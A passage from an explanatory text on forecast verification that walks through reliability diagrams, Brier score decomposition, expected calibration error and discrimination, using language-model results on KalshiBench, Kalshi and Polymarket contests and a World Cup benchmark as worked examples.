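KalshiBench, a test of language models, provides a real example. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built it from questions on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade on future events. Five models answered 300 questions that settled in October and November 2025, after their training data ended. The prompt gave the question and the rules for settling it. It asked for a yes or no, and for a number from 0 to 100 expressing the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". That number is an event forecast. The answer turned out to be "yes" for 121 questions, a base rate of 40.3%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, by now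 an old model, did as follows:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average stated | "Yes" outcomes | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 36 | 5.4% | 7 | 19.4% |
| 10–20% | 32 | 15.1% | 6 | 18.8% |
| 20–30% | 42 | 24.8% | 14 | 33.3% |
| 30–40% | 31 | 35.9% | 11 | 35.5% |
| 40–50% | 36 | 43.9% | 12 | 33.3% |
| 50–60% | 34 | 56.6% | 12 | 35.3% |
| 60–70% | 29 | 64.1% | 21 | 72.4% |
| 70–80% | 24 | 75.1% | 13 | 54.2% |
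| 80–90% | 16 | 85.4% | 11 | 68.8% |
| 90–100% | 20 | 94.6% | 14 | 70.0% |

To turn such a record into a diagram:

1. Group the claims by stated probability. If the forecaster uses only a few numbers, each number can have its own group. Otherwise the usual choice is ten bins of equal width, as here.
2. For each group, calculate the average stated probability and the share of claims that came true.
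3. Plot each group as a point, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis.
4. Draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. Apart from chance, a calibrated forecaster's points lie on it.
5. Add a small histogram of how many claims each group contains.

Meteorologists can usually put many forecasts in each group. The example in the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* pools forecasts for every grid point over North America across 16 years. Claude's groups contain only 16 to 42 forecasts, so chance affects the results much more.

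### Shapes and distances

Claude's points rise less steeply than the diagonal, starting above it, crossing it somewhere in the middle and ending below it. Events that Claude gave about 5% happened 19% of the time, and those it gave about 95% happened 70% of the time. This shape is typical of forecasts that are too extreme. It is also common in weather forecasting, with the crossing near the base rate, according to *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

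Underconfident forecasts produce the opposite shape, a curve steeper than the diagonal. If a forecaster never goes beyond 30% and 70%, but the 30% events happen 10% of the time and the 70% events 90% of the time, the forecaster could have given more extreme probabilities. The whole curve can also lie below the diagonal, which means that events happen less often than stated, or above it, which means that they happen more often. For example, if it rains on 80% of the days with a 100% forecast, that point is below the diagonal. A flat line means that the stated probability carries no information about the outcome. ECMWF shows a noisy diagram for European rainfall four to six months ahead, calls the forecast "not reliable at all", and advises against using it except in unusual circumstances.

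An overconfident forecast is too extreme, which can mean too low as well as too high. Claude's 5% forecasts were too low because Claude was too sure that the events wouldn't happen. When a model instead states its confidence in its own answer to a yes/no question, the probability is normally at least 50%, since otherwise the model would give the other answer. The points then fall only in the right half of the diagram, where a forecast that is too extreme is also too high.

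The histogram shows how many forecasts are behind each point, and so how far to trust it. In one of ECMWF's examples, when the forecast chance of more than 1 mm of rain was 90%, that much fell only 60% of the time. For more than 20 mm, 90% forecasts came true 80% of the time, but there were so few of them that ECMWF has very little confidence in that point. The histogram also shows sharpness, which JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists, defines as the tendency to predict extreme values. ECMWF's guide treats a histogram with most forecasts near 0% or 100% as a reason for more confidence in the system. That seems right only if the points are also near the diagonal, since a forecaster can be sharp just by always saying 0% or 100%. DeepSeek's forecasts of cancer trials, for example, were very sharp but scored worse than forecasting the base rate every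 time.

Two parts of the Brier score can be read from distances on the plot. Reliability error is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of claims at each point. Resolution is the same average, measured to a horizontal line at the base rate instead of the diagonal. For Claude, reliability error is 0.0198 and resolution is 0.0337. Subtracting resolution from reliability error and adding the uncertainty term of 0.2407 gives a Brier score of 0.227, which matches the score Nel reports.

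(ECMWF's guide says that the area between the curve and the diagonal measures the Brier score. It reflects only the reliability error. Model A's points lie exactly on the diagonal, and its Brier score is 0.20.)

Since skill depends on resolution minus reliability error, a group improves the score only if its point is further from the base-rate line than from the diagonal. The no-skill line is halfway between the two. *RelDiag* (Kröner, Rust and colleagues, 2015), the manual for a plotting program, calls the plot with these added lines an attributes diagram. In the previous section, the claims to which model B gave 90% came true 60% of the time, against a base rate of 30%. Their point is therefore 0.3 from both lines and lies on the no-skill line, so all of B's advantage over the base rate comes from its 5% claims. Four of Claude's groups are closer to the base-rate line than to the diagonal,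 which lowers its score. The worst is the 50–60% group, whose events happened less often than the base rate.

### How far calibrated forecasts stray from the diagonal

Suppose a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so that claims in group $k$ really do have probability $p_k$. With $n_k$ claims in the group, the observed frequency will still miss $p_k$ by chance, and the average squared miss is $p_k(1-p_k)/n_k$. Reliability error weights each group by its share of the $N$ claims, $n_k/N$, so the group sizes cancel:

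$$\text{expected reliability error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

For ten groups at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the sum is 1.675. With 300 claims, a perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore has an average reliability error of about 0.0056, however the claims are spread over the groups, as long as none is empty. Claude's error of 0.0198 is three and a half times as large, so most of it is real. On a test with 80 questions, chance alone would produce an error of about that size.

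More groups make the problem worse. If every forecast has a different value and its own group, each observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the reliability error equals the entire Brier score. Siegert notes that having nearly as many groups as forecasts causes problems, and mentions smooth recalibration curves as a way to avoid them.

Chance inflates resolution as well. Sorting the KalshiBench questions into ten groups at random would give a resolution of about 0.0072 (9/300 of the uncertainty term). The two biases have opposite signs in the Brier score and nearly cancel, so the total is much more trustworthy than its parts. When a test has only a few hundred questions, small differences between models in reliability error or resolution may be due to chance.

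Consistency bars are the standard way to show on the diagram how far a point could fall from the diagonal by chance. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2007) introduced them. A computer simulates outcomes for the forecasts, making each claim come true with its stated probability, and calculates the observed frequency in each group. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of each group's frequencies form its bar around the diagonal. A point from the real outcomes that falls outside its bar would be surprising if the forecasts were calibrated.

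The bar for Claude's top group runs from 85% to 100%, because if 20 events each have a 94.6% chance, usually 17 to 20 of them will happen. The observed 70% is far below the bar, and a result that low would have a chance of about one in 2,000. In the 60–70% group, 72% of events happened, which is more than forecast but within the group's bar of roughly 45% to 80%. Four of the ten points lie outside bars calculated this way: the lowest group, the highest, 50–60% and, only just, 70–80%.

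Four points outside their bars is a lot, but one wouldn't mean much, because a calibrated forecaster with ten such bars has up to a 40% chance of at least one point outside. However, the calculation assumes that the outcomes are unrelated, and KalshiBench allows up to two questions from the same series, so accurate bars would be somewhat wider.

### Letting the forecasts choose the bins

Ten bins are a convention, and a different number can change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got drastically different diagrams. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts don't solve this. The usual cause is that many forecasts have the same value right at the edge of a bin, so a slight shift of the edge moves them all into the next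 bin. This problem is especially likely with language models that often state round numbers, since 70% is exactly on the border between two of the usual ten bins.

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP that leaves no bins to choose. It assumes only that claims with a higher stated probability come true at least as often as claims with a lower one. The procedure, which statisticians call the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, is simple:

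1. Put the claims in order of stated probability, with a separate group for each distinct number.
2. Wherever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, merge the two and calculate their joint frequency.
3. Repeat until the frequencies never fall from one group to the next.

The groups that remain are the bins. The European centre's rain forecast for Niamey was the share of 52 computer simulations that showed rain. CORP merged all forecasts in which 9 to 20 simulations showed rain (17% to 38%) into one bin, where it rained 12.5% of the time. Forecasts with 21 to 42 rainy simulations (40% to 81%) formed another bin, where it rained 48.1% of the time.

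CORP works on individual forecasts, but the same merging can be applied to Claude's ten groups. The first two groups merge at 19%, the two between 30% and 50% at 34%, and the two between 60% and 80% at 64%. The resulting curve has roughly three levels. Events happened about 19% of the time when Claude stated less than 20%, about a third of the time when it stated 20% to 60%, and about two thirds of the time above that. On these questions, events happened about as often when Claude stated 25% as when it stated 55%, but about twice as often when it stated 65%. This jump may be partly luck, since it depends on 29 forecasts in one group.

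The fitted curve also gives a recalibrated probability for every forecast, so Siegert's method of subtracting Brier scores yields the three parts directly. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier version of the work, applies this method to 86 forecasts of rain at Niamey. The European system scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate. Its reliability error was 0.066. Its resolution was 0.044, so its forecasts contained some information about the rain, and recalibrating them would have lowered the score to 0.200. A purely statistical forecast scored 0.206 without recalibration.

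Neither part can be negative with this method, because the curve is the best rising fit to outcomes that have already happened. For the same reason, the method doesn't remove the bias from small samples, and recalibration always appears to help a little, even for a forecaster who doesn't need it.

CORP diagrams can show two kinds of band. Consistency bands surround the diagonal, like Bröcker and Smith's bars, and show where the curve would probably lie if the forecasts were calibrated. Confidence bands surround the fitted curve and show where the true curve may lie. Both narrow slowly as claims are added. Halving their width takes four times as many claims if the forecaster uses a limited set of numbers, and eight times as many if every forecast is different. A model that uses only a dozen round numbers is therefore easier to check than one that gives precise values such as 63.7%.

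### Expected calibration error

Machine learning papers usually summarise the diagram in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, weighted by the number of claims:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k w_k\,|p_k - o_k|$$

Unlike reliability error, expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't square the distances between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Model A has an ECE of 0 and model B an ECE of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.15, so B's probabilities are off by 15 percentage points on average. That is easier to understand than a reliability error of 0.0375, which is probably why ECE is popular.

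One serious weakness of ECE, though, is that it depends on the choice of bins. For the same 300 KalshiBench forecasts, Claude's ECE is 0.120 with ten bins, 0.103 with five, 0.078 with two and 0.039 with one. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin.

Chance affects the ECE more when the same claims are split into more bins. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster with 300 claims spread evenly over ten bins, the average ECE is about 0.06. Nel compares Claude's 0.120 with figures of 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually have a higher ECE than that on KalshiBench, so the comparison is fair only if the human figures come from much larger samples.

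ECE also ignores resolution entirely, so model A gets the same perfect 0 as a forecaster who always states the base rate.

### The other models in KalshiBench

The other four diagrams in KalshiBench appear to show very poor calibration, but the diagrams are probably wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, has an ECE of 0.395 and a skill score of −0.80. Events it gave a 90–100% chance happened 33.7% of the time, less often than those it gave a 50–60% chance.

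The prompt asks for the model's confidence that the answer is "yes", but GPT-5.2 seems to have given its confidence in the answer it chose. It answered "no" to 231 of the 300 questions, yet 299 of its 300 numbers were 50 or higher. A reply of "no" with the number 96 is then plotted as a 96% chance of "yes". The mistake is easy to make because the prompt also says that a model that is 70% confident should be correct about 70% of the time, which sounds like a request for confidence in the chosen answer.

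Three other models seem to have done this some of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 must have given a number of 50 or more with at least 162 of its 204 "no" answers, Kimi-K2 with at least 141 of 211, and Qwen3-235B with at least 111 of 228. For Claude the minimum is 14 of 191, so its diagram is much safer to trust. The error is visible because the curve falls. CORP would have hidden it by merging GPT-5.2's five main groups into one level at about 40%, and the model would have looked merely ignorant.

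Nel also reports each model's confidence in the answer it gave, counting a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". These figures largely avoid the mix-up:

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) | Wrong when above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
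| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

All five models were overconfident, even though the prompt told them to be calibrated. Answers given with more than 90% confidence should be wrong less than 10% of the time, but they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. This is ordinary overconfidence, not a collapse in calibration. If its stated probabilities were read as confidence in its answers, GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) would be about 0.15.

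Nel concludes that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, and GPT-5.2's diagram is the main evidence for this. With the corrected reading, GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst of the five, and the models differ in so many other ways that comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning.

The models also used the scale very differently. GPT-5.2 put 104 of its 300 forecasts at 90 or above and another 62 in the eighties, while Claude spread its forecasts fairly evenly. GPT-5.2's highest forecasts carried little extra information, since it was right in about 72% of the answers with more than 90% confidence and about 70% of those with more than 70%. Bins ten points wide can't show whether a model prefers round numbers within a bin. Seeing that would require a histogram with a separate bar for each number.

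### Time, search and newer models

A forecast made the day before an event should be better than one made months earlier. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models, with and without web search, on 150 Kalshi markets at five times, from just after each market opened to just before it closed. It withheld the market price from the models and used it as the reference for their Brier skill scores, which therefore combine calibration and resolution.

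With search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill of 0.17 just after opening and −0.83 just before closing, when all ten models were far behind the market. Their forecasts may still have improved over time, because the price improves as traders learn more, and a model that improves more slowly falls behind.

However, the late forecasts show a hint of underconfidence. When the market price was above 90% or below 10%, every model did much worse than the market. Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points in 81 of 254 such cases, and did better than the market in only 20% of them. If the price is 95%, a forecast that far away must be below 75%. Claude may often have failed to find out that a question was nearly settled, in which case better information would help more than better calibration.

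Search raised the overall skill of all ten models, by 0.14 to 0.59. It lowered skill in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and moment. For instance, GPT-5.2's skill just after opening was 0.125 without search and 0.085 with it. Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, so a difference that small may be due to chance.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) includes reliability diagrams for newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok. For each of the 104 matches, the models searched the web and, about a day before kick-off, gave probabilities for a win by either side and for a draw. The diagrams plot the probability each model gave to the outcome it thought most likely against how often that outcome occurred.

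All four models were underconfident, as their favoured outcomes happened more often than their stated probabilities implied. Their ECE ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. With only 104 matches, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an ECE of about 0.08 if the forecasts filled five bins, so these values are hard to distinguish from zero, let alone from each other.

The shared direction of the four diagrams adds little evidence, because the models made the same pick in 92% of matches and their probabilities followed the betting odds almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The diagrams are therefore nearly the same, and mostly show how the bookmakers' odds compared with the results. The tournament had few upsets. Teams with odds that implied a 48% chance won 62% of the time, and those at 62% won 78% of the time, so anyone who followed the odds would have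 looked underconfident that summer.

We therefore can't yet conclude that newer models are no longer overconfident. The KalshiBench models worked from the question alone on a wide range of topics, while the World Cup models could look up good probabilities for a single sport. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, still finds calibration problems common among language-model forecasters. A fair test would ask the same 2026 models at least several hundred questions, each with and without search.

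The World Cup results also show that ECE has little to do with overall quality. Of the four models, Gemini had the best ECE but the worst Brier score, 0.483 on Brier's original scale, while the model with the worst ECE, Claude, had the best Brier score, 0.471, just behind the betting market's 0.469.

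## Telling likely claims from unlikely ones

Resolution, the part of forecast quality that ECE leaves out, depends on how much a forecaster's groups of claims differ in how often they come true. It is easy to confuse with three other properties:

- Sharpness is how close the stated probabilities are to 0% or 100%, whether or not they are right.
- Discrimination is whether true claims get higher probabilities than false ones.
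- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. For event forecasts, one can count any probability above 50% as a "yes" and any below as a "no".

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. If you picked one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one had the higher confidence, the AUC is how often you would win, with a tie counting as half a win. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. For claims about the world, the pair is one true claim and one false claim. Model B separated the claims better, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.62 for model A.

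Two extreme forecasters show how the four properties differ. Both judge 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true. One gives every claim a 30% probability of being true, while the other gives 0% to every true claim and 100% to every false one.

| | Always states the base rate | Always certain, always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | low | highest possible |
| Accuracy | 70% | 0% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21, the highest possible |
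| Reliability error | 0 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 1 |

The base-rate forecaster is right 70% of the time because "no" is usually the right answer, but does not distinguish any claim from any other. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, point out that resolution ignores direction, which is why the forecaster who is always wrong scores so well on it. That forecaster's AUC is 0 because every false claim gets a higher probability than every true one. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between 0% and 100% is as sharp as the forecaster who is always wrong, but has no resolution.

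Resolution and AUC can differ even more. In *External Correspondence*, Yates (1982) imagines an analyst who forecasts the chance that the Dow Jones average will rise. The analyst gives 0%, 20%, 40% and so on for days when it does rise, and 10%, 30%, 50% and so on for all other days. Resolution is perfect because the same outcome always follows the same number. But if the analyst uses the numbers in each set equally often, the AUC is exactly 0.5, so a higher number doesn't indicate a higher chance of a rise. A reader could still predict the Dow perfectly with a list of which outcome had followed each number in the past.

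Real forecasters rarely behave that way, so the practical difference between resolution and AUC is how the base rate affects them. Resolution can't exceed the uncertainty term, so it must be small when nearly all claims are true or nearly all are false. AUC has no such limit, which makes it more useful for comparing models with different accuracy. It can't replace a proper score, though, because halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

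Accuracy and resolution are easy to confuse when a model states confidence in its answers, because both seem to show how much the model knows. A model that gets 90% of its answers right and always says 90% has no resolution, but one that gets half right, and says 100% for those and 0% for the rest, has a resolution of 0.25. On *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, but Claude answered 76.0% of the questions correctly and Gemini 82.7%. Their uncertainty terms were therefore 0.182 and 0.143. Subtracting the Brier score from each leaves resolution minus reliability error, which is 0.079 for Claude and 0.040 for Gemini, so Claude's percentages were about twice as useful for finding wrong answers.

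Inconsistent terminology makes this harder, so it is safest to check the formula. According to Yates, Sanders used "resolution" for the Brier score that would remain after perfect recalibration, where lower is better. Hebling Vieira calls the same quantity "sharpness". Delong and Wüthrich use "discrimination" for Murphy's resolution.

### What recalibration can and cannot do

Yates complained in 1982 that research emphasised calibration, perhaps while neglecting more important qualities. A good reason to agree is that someone with a record of outcomes can correct a forecaster's calibration afterwards, but not the forecaster's resolution.

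Recalibration uses only the stated number. If a model gave 70% to two claims, both get the same new probability, so recalibration can't tell them apart if the model didn't. At best, every group keeps a number of its own and resolution stays the same. If two groups end up with the same new number, they merge, and resolution falls by

$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1+w_2}\,(o_1-o_2)^2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the groups' shares of all claims and $o_1$ and $o_2$ their observed frequencies. This is never negative, so no relabelling can increase resolution. (Resolution measured in ten bins can still change, because the new numbers may fall into different bins.) Methods that keep the numbers in order, such as Platt scaling, leave the AUC unchanged as well.

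Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the log-odds of every probability by a constant. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the best constant for one Llama model was 17.6. This turns 99% into 56%, and it squeezed all the model's confidences into the range from 44% to 56%. The scaling kept the answers in the same order, and the AUC was only 0.510 beforehand, so there was hardly any information to destroy, though the paper describes the scaling as "destroying discriminative information". The paper's own method changes the model itself, which can create resolution, and it raised the AUC to 0.587.

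Once outcomes are available, almost any signal can be made to look calibrated. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tested ways of measuring the confidence of models that describe another model's internal states. Recalibration on half of the data gave nearly every method a low ECE, including methods that had been more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. A rising curve fitted to such reversed confidences comes out flat at the base rate, so the result is calibrated but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper concludes that AUC is what separates the methods once labels exist. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the confidence that four models stated in words had an AUC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for a calibrated measure of confidence. Recalibrating the stated numbers could improve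 their ECE of 0.16 to 0.27, but it couldn't close the gap in AUC.

Recalibration also depends on three conditions.

It needs many past outcomes for the same forecaster. With 25 claims in a group, the observed frequency can easily be 20 percentage points off by chance, and with 100 claims it can be 10 points off.

For a correction learned from old questions to work on new ones, the new questions have to resemble the old. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a system that estimates how likely a language model's responses are to be correct. On subject areas the system hadn't seen, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.271. Refitting the scale on about 100 labelled examples from the new area restored calibration, but not the system's lost ability to tell correct responses from incorrect ones. The calibration of models' own stated probabilities also varies by task. *BAS* (2026) found that leading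 models had an ECE near zero on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, but could be severely overconfident on harder tasks, especially when they lacked a specific fact. A correction learned from MedQA would therefore do little to reduce overconfidence on those harder tasks.

Finally, the forecaster's behaviour has to stay the same, but companies replace their models every few months. Li and colleagues gave two versions of Claude Opus 34 questions about geopolitics. Version 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102, and version 4.6 had 0.229. The sample is small, but it suggests one version's record may be a poor guide to the next version's performance.

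To increase resolution, a forecaster needs more information about the individual claims. Sometimes it is enough to ask for the model's confidence after it has worked on the question. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 how confident it was about mathematics problems before and after it solved them. Its AUC rose from 0.500 to 0.791, each give or take 0.09. The gain for factual questions was modest, perhaps because writing down a remembered fact provides less new information than working through a problem.

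Asking models about something other than confidence can also help. *Beyond Confidence* had 12 models rate each finished task from 1 to 10 on confidence and on six other scales, including effort and ability. Using the best single scale for each model raised the average AUC by 7 to 10 points over confidence alone. Choosing the best of seven scales after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but effort and ability did best so consistently that luck is an unlikely explanation.

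### An audit of three confidence signals

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) ran the most direct test of how calibration and resolution can diverge, in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They pre-registered the test, fixing their hypotheses and the rules for judging them in advance. They used five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Two of the five were versions of the largest model, one trained to follow instructions and one not.

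Three of the six task sets tested factual recall, using PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and the deliberately difficult questions of SimpleQA. The other three tested reasoning, using school arithmetic from GSM8K, easier problems from MATH, and harder problems from MATH. Each of the 30 combinations of model and task had 500 questions, split into 300 for training, 100 for calibration and 100 for the final test. The team checked 200 automatically graded answers by hand and agreed with 195 of the grades.

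They compared three signals:

- For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted each label to a fixed probability.
- For agreement, the model answered the question ten times, and the researchers measured how far the answers matched.
- For the internal probe, a simple classifier read the model's internal state just before it began to answer. The researchers trained it to predict whether the ten answers would disagree.

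Ghosh and colleagues wrongly expected agreement to be the best calibrated signal and stated confidence the worst. Across all the test questions available for each signal, the ECE was 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, and chance could explain the difference. But these figures covered different sets of questions, about 2,400 each for agreement and the probe and only 1,166 for stated confidence, so the researchers also compared the signals on the 842 test questions that had all three. The models answered 28% of these correctly. Stated confidence had already been recalibrated separately for each combination of model and task.

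| Signal | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the signals by ECE reverses their order by Brier score. Agreement's reliability error is 0.006 higher than stated confidence's, but its resolution is 0.032 higher, a gain about five times as large as the loss. With always stating the base rate as the baseline, stated confidence has a skill of 0.15 and agreement has a skill of 0.28.

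With 842 questions in ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster a reliability error of up to about 0.002. Stated confidence and the probe are therefore about as well calibrated as this test can show, but the error for agreement is larger than chance would explain. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this is because agreement among ten samples gives a coarse score that is often near one end of the scale.

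Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate. In 9 of the 10 combinations that supplied the 842 questions, it never went above 50% after recalibration. When a label is only weakly related to whether an answer is right, recalibration moves it towards the base rate, where it can't be far off on average. Ghosh and colleagues compare the result to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

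Even 0.032 may overstate how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose models get 10% of answers right on one task and 50% on another equally large one. A forecaster who knows only which task a question belongs to would have a resolution of 0.04, despite being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones within either task. Because the researchers recalibrated each combination separately and then pooled the results, some of the measured resolution probably comes from differences in difficulty between tasks.

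The audit has other limits. The Qwen2.5 models date from 2024 and are tiny by current standards, and the matched questions come from only a third of the combinations. The 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training used almost only two of the five labels, so the audit had to exclude its stated confidence. Measuring agreement also takes about ten times as much computing, because the model has to answer ten times. The results show that a low ECE can hide poor resolution, but not that stated confidence from a 2026 frontier model has the same weakness.

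Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a similar pattern in another small model, Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They graded 10,705 answers, nearly all to questions about an accompanying passage, and about 81% were correct.

| Signal | ECE | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
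| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 |
| Average token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 |
| Classifier trained on internal states | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 |

The classifier has the most resolution, but it is so poorly calibrated that its Brier score is no better than that of always forecasting the base rate. Perfect recalibration would lower its score to about 0.09, while the score for stated confidence would stay near 0.15. Someone who chose by ECE or by the raw Brier score would therefore reject the signal that would score best after recalibration.

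The stated scores also took only 8 different values across all 10,705 answers. A threshold of 0.5 let through nearly every answer, right or wrong. Recalibration can't help either. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) notes that a score with four values still allows only four thresholds after recalibration.

Stated confidence that lacks resolution can also be poorly calibrated. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) applied the decomposition to reasoning models from two families and found low resolution and a high reliability error caused by systematic overconfidence.

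### Agents against the market

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use Murphy's identity to compare AI agents with prices on Polymarket. Since the uncertainty term cancels, the agent's lead over the market, measured in Brier score, is

$$\text{lead} = (\text{resolution}_{\text{agent}} - \text{resolution}_{\text{market}}) + (\text{reliability error}_{\text{market}} - \text{reliability error}_{\text{agent}})$$

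If the market is already well calibrated, the second bracket can add very little. To win, an agent has to separate likely events from unlikely ones better than the traders do.

The paper illustrates this with results for agents named after Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and other models, with about 350 forecasts each. They look like measurements, but they come from a simulation, and the names are placeholders. With descriptions in place of the names, four of the rows are:

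| Simulated forecaster | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with its own information | 0.011 | 0.065 | 0.195 |
| Market | 0.008 | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| Agent that copies the market with errors | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.207 |
| Random numbers | 0.096 | 0.009 | 0.338 |

The copying agent has the lowest reliability error of the four but still scores worse than the market, because its errors make it less able to separate likely claims from unlikely ones than the market prices are. This is a useful illustration, but it isn't evidence about any real model.

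The paper also calculates how many forecasts a real contest would need. If an event has probability $q$, the market's forecast is $b$ and the agent's is $p$, the agent's lead on that question has a variance of $4q(1-q)(b-p)^2$. For even odds and a typical disagreement of 15 percentage points, the standard deviation is 0.15 per question. Over 350 questions, the average lead has a standard error of 0.008, which is just small enough to detect a true lead of 0.02 four times out of five. Detecting a lead of 0.01 as reliably takes four times as many questions.

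Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a real model, Claude Opus 4.6. They organised copies of it in five ways and gave each arrangement the same 100 Polymarket questions, all settled after the model's training data ended. The agents couldn't search the web but could look up recent market prices. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also incorrectly cite the simulated agents labelled Grok and GLM as an "empirical observation".

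| Arrangement | Reliability error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.153 |
| Average of three independent agents | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.159 |
| Planner that delegates to specialists | 0.025 | 0.112 | 0.162 |
| Agents that criticise each other | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.170 |
| Agents that discuss until they agree | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.181 |

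None of the arrangements beat the market, which scored 0.152. The agents that had to agree had the lowest resolution. The researchers had predicted this because they thought forced agreement would remove useful differences of opinion, but 100 questions are too few to confirm it. With ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a reliability error of about 0.017 by chance, which is in the middle of the range in the table. The researchers draw no formal conclusions about reliability or resolution, and none of the differences in Brier score were statistically significant at the usual threshold in their paired tests.

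A resolution of about 0.1 is clearly better than chance, but much of it may come from the market prices. The researchers chose questions with prices spread roughly evenly from 0% to 100%. A calibrated forecaster with evenly spread probabilities has a resolution of 1/12, or about 0.083, so an agent could achieve most of that resolution by copying the price. When Claude Opus was given only the question, its resolution was about 0.034, both on the 300 KalshiBench questions and on some 1,500 newer Polymarket questions in the study by Li and colleagues.

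Decompositions for later models are rare, and one of them is inconsistent. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and two other models on events from 2023 and 2024. The three parts it lists for Opus 4.7 imply a Brier score of 0.218, slightly worse than always stating the base rate, but it reports 0.102. Ordinary binning can't explain a gap that large. If the score, the uncertainty term and the reliability error are correct, the resolution must have been about 0.12. Much of that resolution would reflect memory, because the events had happened before the models' training data ended.

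## The choice of base rate and of questions

The mix of questions in a test can also produce resolution. Suppose half the claims belong to a topic where 10% come true, and half to a topic where 90% do. A forecaster who knows these two rates and nothing else states 10% for every claim on the first topic and 90% for every claim on the second. Within each topic this scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same as the topic's base rate, so the skill is zero. But if an analyst pools the topics, the base rate is 50% and the reference score is 0.25, so

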